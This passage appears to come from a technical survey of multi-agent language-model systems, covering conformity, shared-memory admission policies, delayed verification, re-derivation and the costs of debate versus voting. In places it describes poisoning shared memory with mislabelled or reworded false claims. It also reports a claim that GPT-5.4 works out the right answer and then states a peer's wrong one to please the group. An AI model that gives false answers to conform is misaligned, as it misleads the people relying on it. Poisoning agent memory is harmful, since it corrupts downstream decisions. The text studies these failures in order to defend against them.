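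The program uses two searches to find a set of messages to remove. The first takes out every message, then puts back those that leave support low. The second starts with no messages and adds them until support returns. These searches produce a shortlist of up to eight messages, and the program tests every combination of them. It picks the smallest combination whose removal eliminates at least 70% of the support that the messages had added. If no combination meets that threshold, it uses the result of the first search. This must have happened in some of the 220 cases, since the average removal was larger than eight messages.

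Much of this procedure may be unnecessary when the problem is simply repetition. Removing the same number of messages in order of sufficiency left 4% of answers false. GPT-6 Astra also left 4% false when it read the conversation and named a smallest set of messages to remove, although its prompt mentioned removing every copy of repeated information.

The more serious limitation is that someone has to specify which answer the method should undermine. In recordings of Among Us, a game in which crewmates try to vote out hidden impostors, the removals cut repeats of wrong votes from 89% to 39%, but also cut repeats of correct votes from 92% to 54%. In a task-allocation experiment, they cut repeats of a poor choice from 82% to 60% and repeats of a harmless choice from 97% to 55%. By these figures, the method blocks many good answers too unless something else has already identified the false claim.

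The scheduling task was also favourable because an agent that has read nothing about a trip may well assume that there isn't one, which was the correct answer. A designer who doesn't know which messages are false could remove all of them and have the agent solve the problem again from scratch, but that helps only if the agent can find the answer without its peers.

### Holding a claim outside shared memory

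A program can also keep a claim from spreading. *The Price of Safety* (2026) groups defences for agent memory by whether they act when an agent stores information, when the agent retrieves it, or just before it affects a decision. A hold can work at storage or just before a decision.

*Gamma* (2026), a memory system for robots that handle objects, implements a hold on unconfirmed claims. Its agents sometimes report that an action is complete because it usually would be by then, without having seen it happen. A verifier compares each claim with the current camera images and can admit, correct, reject or defer it. A deferred claim goes into a pending set, where it has no effect. The verifier checks it again at every step until evidence settles it, rather than holding it for a fixed time. Meanwhile, the robot continues with its previous subgoal, so a premature report only leads it to try again.

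In *A Benchmark and Diagnostic Study of Epistemic Admission in Shared Agent Memory*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured what such checks stop and what they lose. Six agents worked for six rounds with a shared store of claims. A policy could admit each new claim, keep it private, request more evidence or abstain. Other agents could read only admitted claims. Afterwards, a separate agent answered a question using only the store.

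Apart from admitting everything or nothing, the main policies were:

- Majority vote admits a claim if a cited source supports it and no visible source contradicts it.
- The model judge asks a language model to decide.
- The source-type rule admits a claim with recent support from an authoritative type of source, as long as nothing contradicts it.
- The independence rule requires two supporting sources after the program has merged near-identical texts.

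Each cell gives the share of false claims that the policy refused, followed by the share of true claims that it lost.

| Policy | Qwen3.5-9B | Gemma-3-12B | Llama-3.1-8B | Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 0%, 3.6% | 35.1%, 54.1% | 89.2%, 90.0% | 32.8%, 47.1% |
| Model judge | 0%, 0% | 1.2%, 2.5% | 67.5%, 67.7% | 52.7%, 56.5% |
| Source-type rule | 83.9%, 51.9% | 85.5%, 53.7% | 86.3%, 86.7% | 88.0%, 65.2% |
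| Independence rule | 69.4%, 87.3% | 74.2%, 87.7% | 88.1%, 94.9% | 75.0%, 89.2% |

Only the source-type rule rejected a clearly larger share of false claims than of true ones, and it did not do so with Llama. The independence rule rejected a larger share of true claims than of false ones with every model, because a true claim with only one source can never meet it.

Losing a true claim matters less if the store already contains the same fact. With Claude Opus 5, the source-type rule cut false final answers from 44% to 6%, while correct answers fell from 73% to 60% of the cases that had a correct answer. The independence rule cut false answers to 14%, but correct answers fell to 17%.

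One group of scenarios comes close to testing whether waiting for evidence helps. Two agents received contradictory information at the same time, and an authoritative confirmation arrived two rounds later. With Qwen, unrestricted sharing put 18 false and 20 true entries into the store, while the source-type rule admitted 18 true entries and no false ones. In another group, apparently without an authoritative source, unrestricted sharing admitted 5 false and 15 true entries, and the rule admitted none. A hold that waits for a particular kind of evidence is useful only if that evidence arrives. The true entries the rule admitted in the first group may have been the confirmations themselves, so the result doesn't establish that releasing held claims works.

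The rule also depends on accurate source labels. When a reworded copy of a false claim was labelled as coming from an official register, the final agent repeated the claim in 70% of cases. Even a policy based on perfect knowledge of who had copied whom admitted 95% of false claims that had an independent second source, compared with 90% of true ones. Two independent sources can both be wrong, as Li and colleagues had arranged in these scenarios.

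When the store held a false claim and nothing to contradict it, the final agent repeated the claim in 98% of 553 tests. When the store also held one true competing claim, the agent gave only the false value in 15% of 160 tests and named both values in another 46. The true claim helped less as false entries accumulated. When the store held at least three false entries and a true one, the agent gave only the false value in 42% of 24 tests.

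Showing agents both sides of an unresolved disagreement may therefore be an alternative to withholding both. But all the tests with a competing claim came from scenarios in which a confirmation arrived later, so the true entry may also have looked more authoritative. The final agent had no other source, so one would expect a figure below 98% for an agent with relevant knowledge. None of the policies could withdraw an entry, and none of the 1,695 false entries they admitted was corrected.

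### Delaying acceptance and delaying correction

A checker may need two rounds to check a claim, whether the claim waits outside the store or enters at once. In the earlier factory example, delaying acceptance would keep agents from using the wrong year to calculate the factory's age during those two rounds. If the program lets the claim in at once and delays only the correction, an agent may recommend an inspection before the right year arrives.

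Itkin (2026), in *Delayed Verification in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, studies late correction with a mathematical model. Each agent's belief is a number, and its error is how far that number is above or below the truth. In every round, agents move towards their neighbours' beliefs, faulty agents may pull them away from the truth, and a verifier pushes them back. The verifier's push depends on the error an agent had some rounds earlier.

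Without neighbours or faulty agents, the model reduces to

*x*(*t* + 1) = *x*(*t*) − *k* *x*(*t* − *d*),

where *x* is the error, *k* is the strength of the correction and *d* is the delay in rounds. The error dies out only if *k* is above 0 and below

2 sin(π / (4*d* + 2)).

This limit is 2 with no delay, 1 with a delay of one round, about 0.62 with a delay of two rounds and about 0.28 with a delay of five. In the table, the error is 10 at the start and in the rounds before it.

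| Round | *k* = 0.8, no delay | *k* = 0.8, delay of two | *k* = 0.3, delay of two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 7 |
| 2 | 0.4 | −6 | 4 |
| 3 | 0.1 | −14 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.0 | −15.6 | −1.1 |
| 8 | 0.0 | 21.5 | −1.6 |

In the middle column, the error falls to 2 after one round, but the verifier is still responding to the old error of 10, so it subtracts 8 twice more. By the time it responds to the overshoot, the belief is far too low, and the next swing is larger. A weaker correction overshoots a little and then settles.

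Pulling agents towards accurate neighbours can raise the limit if the neighbours' messages arrive immediately. If those messages are as late as the verifier's, their pull adds to *k* and counts towards the same limit. In a simulation where the correction levelled off for large errors, swings began at a strength within about 2% of the prediction.

Itkin also tested six language models on eight questions with numerical answers. A program calculated each correction from the formula and told the agents to follow it. With a correction strength of 0.5 and a delay of five rounds, the answers went both clearly above and clearly below the truth in 58% to 100% of runs, depending on the model. With no delay, this happened in at most 4% of runs. Because the program dictated the corrections, the experiment shows only that agents can reproduce the swings a delayed correction produces, not that they respond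 to an ordinary verifier this way.

A second experiment used 400 factual questions. Three agents discussed each question with four peers that never changed their wrong answers, while a verifier commented either on the agents' latest answers or on their answers from five rounds earlier. Itkin could not determine whether the delay made the errors more or less variable, mainly because agents often declined to answer. On one question set, the share of correct answers was 59.8% without the delay and 61.2% with it. On the other, it was 78.1% without the delay and 79.1% with it. Both differences could be due to chance.

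These shares cover only the second half of a 48-step discussion, so they don't show how much late correction harms a group that acts after a few rounds. The mathematical result is also hard to apply to a yes-or-no claim, because a group can't overshoot the truth when there are only two possible answers. The September 2026 revision of the paper corrects how the earlier experiments counted delays and does not claim that late verification generally destabilises factual debates.

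However, a cooling-off period for every new claim also delays corrections. If each claim has to wait two rounds, agents go on using 2011 as the factory's opening year while the message that it opened in 2014 waits. The delay protects the group from new errors but prolongs those it already has. Exempting corrections would avoid this, but then any agent could avoid the wait for a false claim by presenting it as a correction.

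### When a true claim can't wait

While a claim is on hold, the agent's receptivity to it is zero. This does no harm if the hold ends before the agent has to answer. If it doesn't, the agent falls back on its own answer. On SimpleQA, Hussain and Nielbo's models accepted nearly all corrections from unanimous peers, and a hold that was still in place when they answered would have blocked those corrections.

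Suppose an agent reports that criminals have taken over a customer's account and recommends closing it. Checking the report takes two hours. Closing the account by mistake would cost $10,000, and each hour of inaction costs *L* dollars if the report is true. If the report is true with probability *p* and the check is always right, a hold pays when

(1 − *p*) × 10,000 > *p* × 2*L*.

With *p* at 50%, the hold is worth it as long as *L* is below $5,000 an hour. If 90% of such reports are true, *L* must be below about $560 an hour. A real check also rejects some true reports, which lowers both figures.

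A cooling-off period does less harm if the program holds back only the actions that are hard to undo. In the example, the agent could suspend payments immediately and close the account after the check. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (2026) proposes a guard of this kind for agents that rely on stored memories. The guard lets ordinary actions through at once. Before an action that commits the agent to something, it lists the remembered facts the action depends on and uses a limited verification budget to check them. If a required fact is probably wrong, the guard reports this to the agent, which can propose a different action. If a required fact can't be verified, or the verifiers' results conflict and the conflict isn't resolved, the agent does not take the action. The customer's account would then stay open even if the report was true.

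## Making agents derive the answer again

Holding a claim back helps only if something checks it in the meantime. An agent can do one such check itself by working out the answer again from the original question and evidence. This finds a mistake only if the agent goes back to the step where it was made. In the factory example, an agent that just repeats the subtraction of 2011 from 2026 will still get 15. It has to look up the opening year to find the mistake.

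Designers can arrange re-derivation in four ways:

- Deriving before reading: the agent works out and records its own answer before it sees its peers' answers.
- Deriving after reading: the agent sees its peers' answers, then works through the question before it replies.
- Separate derivation: the program gives the question to another instance of the model, which never sees the peers' answers.
- Outside check: the agent runs a calculation or consults a source.

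In the shop example, the peers say the price is "the same" after a 20% rise and a 20% cut. An agent that reads their answer before deriving its own has it in its prompt while it works, whereas a separate instance is given only the question. A calculator gives 0.96 times the original price whatever the peers said, provided the agent enters the right numbers.

All four procedures rely on three assumptions, each of which can fail: the agent's derivation does not depend on what its peers said, the derivation tends to reach the truth, and the agent reports what it finds.

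### Answers chosen before the reasoning

An agent's derivation may depend on its peers' responses if it reads them first. *Who Convinced Whom?* tested this by interrupting agents. Three copies of a model debated for three rounds, and the researchers collected the responses in which an agent had changed its answer. They cut off each response before the first word of its reasoning and added the opening of a final-answer line, so the agent had to pick an option at once. They did the same with agents that had reconsidered for three rounds without seeing any peers. The table shows how often the forced choice matched the new answer in the agent's original response.

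| Model | Changes after reading peers | Changes without peers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 65.4% | 22.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 52.4% | 35.4% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 48.5% | 12.6% |

In roughly half to two-thirds of the cases where a model changed its answer after a peer's message, it already favoured the new answer before writing any reasoning, so the reasoning it then wrote was closer to a justification than a derivation. Among agents that kept their answer, the choice they were forced to make before reasoning matched that answer 97% to 99% of the time. Any agents that first leaned towards their peers and then reasoned their way back would be in the remaining 1% to 3%, so this seems to have been rare. However, many of the agents that kept their answer faced no disagreement.

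In two controls on Qwen3.5-9B, the researchers inserted other text. Neutral filler before the forced choice hardly changed the result, but reasoning about a different question reduced the gap between the two conditions from 43.0 percentage points to 4.6. The early choice is therefore probably a strong leaning that later text can still overturn.

An agent that chooses its answer early may still have been persuaded by its peers' arguments, which it read along with their answers. When the researchers showed Qwen3.5-9B the arguments and the answers separately, the arguments accounted for 69% of their combined influence. Whether the agent was persuaded by its peers or simply copied their answers, the reasoning it writes afterwards is not an independent check.

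### Reasoning that still reduces conformity

A derivation can be useful even if peers have influenced it. In Soffer and colleagues' experiment, chain of thought halved conformity even though the agents read seven identical wrong answers before they began to reason.

Reasoning also made the peers' identity matter less. Without reasoning, models followed a wrong majority from their own group more than twice as often as one from another group. With reasoning, they did so at rates of 8.1% for their own group and 5.6% for another group, and neither rate differed significantly from the 6.7% for unlabelled peers. Group identity still had a small effect only in the arbitrary colour groups.

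The majority was always wrong in these tests, so the results don't show how models respond when the majority is right. A model that reasons more might also reject more corrections, as happened when Qu and colleagues tested chain of thought.

### Questions with an answer to work out

Hussain and Nielbo showed 23 models the usual unanimous answers from four peers, then asked them to work through the question step by step before answering. Each model could write up to 2,048 tokens (pieces of text, often whole words). The peers' answers were already in the prompt, so the models worked through the question after reading them.

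Across all of MMLU, reasoning raised resistance by 2.6 points and receptivity by 2.2, but neither change was statistically significant. Hussain and Nielbo then divided the 57 subjects into 20 in which a model can work out most answers, such as mathematics and physics, and 37 that mainly require recall. The table shows the changes in percentage points.

| Questions | Resistance | Receptivity |
|---|---|---|
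| MMLU, derivable subjects | +7.2 | +9.6 |
| MMLU, recall subjects | +0.9 | −1.3 |
| GPQA | +4.7 | −10.0 |
| SimpleQA | +5.9 | −7.3 |

On subjects where answers can be derived, reasoning improved both resistance and receptivity, which no change in prompt wording had done. It had no clear effect on subjects that rely on recall. On GPQA and SimpleQA, it raised resistance but lowered receptivity, a trade-off similar to the one among prompts on the resistance–receptivity frontier.

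Suppose an agent disagrees with its unanimous peers on 100 questions, and the peers are right on 80 and the agent on 20. Reasoning would add about nine correct final answers if the questions came from the derivable subjects (80 × 0.096 + 20 × 0.072), but would remove about seven if they came from GPQA.

GPQA questions also have answers that a specialist can work out, but reasoning helps only if the model can complete the derivation. These models got most GPQA questions wrong, and a failed derivation gives an agent a reason to reject a peer's correct answer. SimpleQA questions involve almost nothing to derive. More capable models can complete more derivations, so reasoning probably helps them on more questions.

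Hussain and Nielbo divided the subjects after they had seen that reasoning helped on MMLU and not on the other two sets, so the division could have been fitted to the results. To check it, they gave the written rule to a rater who knew nothing about the study, and the rater placed 56 of the 57 subjects in the same group as they had. The contrast also appeared in each half of the subject lists. Both checks use the same models and questions, though, so confirming the result would need new ones. The gain in receptivity is also uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.4 to 19.2 points.

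The experiment also has no condition in which models reasoned without peers. The models gave their original answers immediately, so reasoning alone might have corrected some of the wrong ones, whatever the peers said. The gain would still be useful to a designer, but it doesn't prove that reasoning made the models better at judging their peers.

### Right reasoning and a wrong answer

An agent might also derive the right answer and then report its peers' wrong one. Shehata and Li (2026), in *The Bystander Effect in Multi-Agent Reasoning*, claim that GPT-5.4 does this. They asked three models to find an identifier by connecting three facts scattered among about 500 tokens of random log entries. Every prompt included a wrong identifier, presented as a preliminary guess.

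In some prompts, Shehata and Li mentioned no reviewers. In others, they said that one reviewer would check the work, or that two, three or five reviewers had already agreed on the wrong identifier. They invented the reviewers and gave no reasons for the reviewers' choice. They placed the task inside texts from three existing test sets, using the texts only as background. The table shows the share of correct answers with no reviewers and with two who agreed on the wrong identifier.

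| Background text | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA (tasks for general assistants) | 100% → 43% | 97% → 59% | 100% → 100% |
| SWE-bench (software problems) | 100% → 23% | 100% → 83% | 100% → 100% |
| Multi-Challenge (conversations) | 98% → 9% | 87% → 59% | 52% → 50% |

With the SWE-bench texts and two reviewers, GPT-5.4 adopted the wrong identifier in 74% of trials. A second model scored GPT-5.4's reasoning on how many of the three necessary facts it included, and the average was 3.40 out of 5. Shehata and Li treat this as a validity of 0.68, which is 0.45 higher than the accuracy of 0.23. They conclude from this gap that the model computes the right answer and then deliberately gives a false one to satisfy the group.

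The averages do not establish this. The scale starts at 1, so reasoning that cites no log records still has a "validity" of 0.2. If all the correct trials scored 5, the incorrect ones would have averaged about 2.9, which is possible even if none of them cited all three facts. A trial could also cite all three facts without connecting them. Shehata and Li's claim depends on how many trials had a complete derivation before a wrong answer, but they do not report that number.

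Part of the failure may lie in the derivation itself. With the SWE-bench texts, GPT-5.4 scored 4.94 when the prompt mentioned no reviewers, so it cited fewer facts after reading that two reviewers agreed. The score also depends on how much a model writes. With the GAIA texts and no reviewers, GPT-5.4 scored 1.07 and still answered every question correctly. Shehata and Li acknowledge that the score is informative only where the model normally writes out its derivation.

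They also describe two reviewers as the point at which GPT-5.4 breaks down. But the single reviewer in their experiment had not endorsed any answer, so the claim of agreement alone could explain the drop at two. Adding more reviewers did not lower accuracy further, and on SWE-bench it rose from 23% with two reviewers to 37% with five.

An agent's final answer sometimes contradicts its own derivation. In Joswin and colleagues' example, Gemma-2-9B worked out the correct medical values and then chose an option that contradicted them. How often this happens is unclear. A program could catch such cases by comparing the final answer with the reasoning above it, but this would not help when the reasoning is short or already follows the peers. Claude Sonnet 4.6 almost never adopted the wrong identifier, so not all recent models have this problem.

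### Answering before reading peers

If reading what its peers wrote distorts an agent's derivation, the simplest remedy is to have each agent derive its answer first. Many debates already begin this way, but in some, one agent proposes an answer and the others respond in turn. In *Voting or Consensus?*, Kaesberg, Becker and colleagues (2025) modified such a debate among three agents running on Llama 3 8B so that every agent drafted its own answer before the discussion began, a method they call All-Agents Drafting.

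They tested it with seven ways of reaching a group decision on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that take several steps to answer. They report an average gain of 3.3 points, but the mean accuracies they give, 58.3% and 62.8%, differ by 4.5 points. The gain was largest under two kinds of voting, and two of the other methods showed no real improvement.

A stricter version did better. Agents again drafted separately, and in later rounds they could see one another's previous solutions but not discuss them. Accuracy rose 7.4 points to 65.7%, though this version works only when the group votes. Hiding the final answers and sharing only the reasoning lowered accuracy to 51.9%. Kaesberg and colleagues attribute the gains to more varied answers, but variety alone evidently isn't enough, because telling agents to be critical made their answers about as varied as the stricter version did and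 raised accuracy by only 1.1 points.

The study measured accuracy, not conformity, so it does not show whether agents that had drafted an answer were better at resisting wrong peers. Another experiment in *Who Convinced Whom?* suggests why they might be. The researchers swapped the labels on two responses in the prompt, so that a peer's response appeared as the agent's own earlier one. They left the text unchanged, but the swap multiplied the odds of the agent choosing that response's answer over the other by two to four, depending on the model. Moving the response elsewhere in the prompt had almost no effect.

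An agent therefore gives extra weight to whatever it treats as its own earlier writing. This makes it more likely to keep its first answer, whether that answer is right or wrong. Consistent with this, Qu and colleagues found that agents with a written rationale kept more of their wrong answers when all their peers were right.

### Keeping agents apart until the vote

Agents that first derive their own answers can still converge once they read one another's. A program can avoid this by keeping the agents apart until it counts their votes. In *The Cost of Consensus*, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) compared these two arrangements in teams of ten copies of one model. Each agent answered a question and then revised its answer twice. In the debate condition, it read its nine peers' answers and shortened reasoning. In the self-correction condition, it saw only its own previous answer. A third condition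 replaced the peers' reasoning with reasoning about unrelated problems. A vote decided the team's answer in every condition.

GSM-Hard consists of school mathematics problems with unusually large numbers, and MMLU-Hard covers five difficult MMLU subjects.

| Model and question set | Debate | Unrelated reasoning | Self-correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, GSM-Hard | 58.8% | 63.2% | 61.0% |
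| Ministral-3-8B, GSM-Hard | 20.7% | 31.3% | 48.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM-Hard | 39.3% | 40.3% | 41.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MMLU-Hard | 60.7% | 65.0% | 66.7% |
| Ministral-3-8B, MMLU-Hard | 62.0% | 65.3% | 65.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MMLU-Hard | 45.0% | 43.7% | 47.7% |

Self-correction beat debate in all six comparisons, though the differences for Llama could be due to chance. On GSM-Hard, Qwen even did better with reasoning about unrelated problems than with reasoning about the actual problem. Reducing the number of peers from nine to two did not make debate better than self-correction.

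The largest gap, for Ministral on GSM-Hard, is partly an artefact of the 350-token limit on each turn. Ministral wrote longer responses after reading its peers' responses, and the limit cut many of them off before they reached a usable answer. On MMLU-Hard, where Bertalanič and Fortuna raised the limit to 1,024 tokens, the gap was 3.3 points.

In *Who Convinced Whom?*, debate was slightly more accurate than a vote on the agents' first answers, by 1.2 points for two models and a statistically inconclusive 0.5 points for the third. But unanimous wrong answers were 3.1 to 7.4 points more common after debate than after the same number of rounds of separate reflection. Unanimous wrong answers are especially harmful when a program or person treats agreement as a sign of reliability.

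The same paper summarises *Debate or Vote*, a 2025 study by Choi and colleagues, which found that majority voting produces most of the gains that others had credited to debate. Debate alone did not raise the expected share of correct answers, so exchanging messages moved agents away from the truth about as much as towards it. This fits Hao and colleagues' finding that group votes were equally accurate whether agents had read their peers' reasoning or reflected alone.

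All of these groups worked on questions that each agent could attempt by itself. When agents hold different pieces of evidence, as in Mansuri and colleagues' hiring task, keeping them apart would also prevent them from combining that evidence. The program could then share the agents' findings and withhold their conclusions, but sharing only reasoning worked poorly on StrategyQA, so this should be tested first.

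### Copies that repeat an error

A separate instance avoids the peers' influence but may still make the same mistake. Copies of one model have identical weights, so they share the facts and errors learned in training. Random sampling can give them different results when the model has no strongly favoured answer or errs only occasionally, but an error that the model makes consistently will appear in nearly every copy.

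In Bertalanič and Fortuna's results, copies of the same model showed a strong tendency to fail together. A single Qwen2.5-7B agent got 25.6% of the GSM-Hard problems right at its first attempt. If ten such agents failed independently, all ten would be wrong on 0.744¹⁰, or about 5%, of the problems, but all ten were wrong on 60.3%. Not all of this difference comes from the agents being copies, because some problems are hard for any model. The agents may also have given different wrong answers, but a vote could not have found the right answer on those problems. Even after two rounds of self-correction, no agent in the team had the right answer on 29.7% of the problems.

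Agreement between copies is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between independent sources, but stronger evidence than repetition of a single source. Suppose a question has two possible answers and each copy has a 70% chance of deriving the right one. If two copies derive their answers independently, both are right with probability 0.49 and both are wrong with probability 0.09, so an answer they agree on is about 84% likely to be right. Now suppose the second copy repeats the first one's answer half the time and derives its own independently the other half. Both are then right with probability 0.595 and both wrong with probability 0.195, so an answer they agree on is only about 75% likely to be right.

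The researchers behind *Who Convinced Whom?* express this overlap as a number of independent voters. For three agents, it is

*n* = 3 / (1 + 2ρ),

where ρ is the correlation between their successes on a question. When ρ is 0, the three agents count as three voters. When ρ is 0.5, as in the example with the half-dependent instance, they count as 1.5. On questions where the copies had disagreed at first, twelve rounds of debate left three agents with the weight of 1.02 to 1.07 voters. After twelve rounds of separate reflection, they had the weight of 1.70 to 2.10.

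Separating agents preserves some independence even when they are copies of the same model. These figures probably overstate that independence for questions in general, because they exclude questions on which all three copies gave the same answer from the start, including those that reflect their firmest shared misconceptions. A different model would be less likely to share those misconceptions, but it also has to be accurate enough to be worth consulting, since Hu's mixed groups did worse than their best member.

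### Checking with a tool or a source

A calculation or a document can correct a mistake that every copy of a model makes. Hussain and Nielbo expect such checks to help on questions where reasoning does not, because the result doesn't depend on the model completing the derivation itself, but they did not test this.

One reason for caution comes from an experiment in which Kaesberg and colleagues showed agents the final answer after a debate and asked whether they wanted to change it. Agents that also received text retrieved from Wikipedia challenged the answer about as often as the others, and their replacement answers were no better. On the test's two reasoning sets, the changes made the result worse in about 3% of cases.

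Sources may still be useful despite this result. The agents did not choose what to look up, and the retrieved text may not have contained the fact they needed. The agents also used Llama 3, which is much weaker than current models. A program that searches for one specific fact, such as the year a factory opened, might do far better.

The same experiment supports hiding the discussion from a checker. Agents that could read the whole debate challenged its conclusion less often than agents that saw only the conclusion. Kaesberg and colleagues report a reduction of 10% overall and 60% on StrategyQA. But the challenges did not improve the answers, so more of them would not have made these groups more accurate.

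A tool checks only what an agent gives it. In the die problem from Wynn and colleagues' debate, a calculator would have confirmed GPT-4o-mini's wrong answer. To find the error, the agent would have had to derive the probability again from the faces of the die. Likewise, searching for the factory's opening year doesn't check the claim if the search returns the blog post that started the error.

### Computing costs

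Re-derivation uses far more tokens than an immediate answer, which takes one token on a multiple-choice question, but usually fewer than debate. In Bertalanič and Fortuna's experiment, a team of Qwen2.5-7B agents used 5,396 tokens per GSM-Hard problem with self-correction and 18,240 with debate. Across the six combinations of model and question set, debate used 2.2 to 3.4 times as many tokens as self-correction.

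Most of debate's extra cost comes from reading. When each of ten agents reads nine peers, the program delivers 90 messages every round. In the Qwen example, agents wrote 2,336 tokens and read 3,060 with self-correction, while with debate they wrote 2,428 and read 15,812. Providers usually charge less for text that a model reads than for text it writes, so the difference in price is smaller than the difference in tokens. If a written token costs five times as much as a read one, debate in this example costs about 1.9 times as much as self-correction, compared with 3.4 times if all tokens cost the same.

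A team may not be necessary. Bertalanič and Fortuna also gave a single agent ten times the usual writing allowance and asked it to check its own work. It matched or beat the debating team while using a fraction of the compute. With Qwen2.5-7B, the single agent scored 6.0 points higher than the team on MMLU-Hard.

A program can save more model calls by asking for another derivation only when agents disagree. In Hao and colleagues' experiment, the five copies of GPT-4o disagreed on about a fifth of the questions, so one extra derivation for each disputed question would have added about 4% to the calls needed for the first answers. But this rule would have skipped every question on which all five copies made the same mistake, and those questions most need a different model, a tool or a source.
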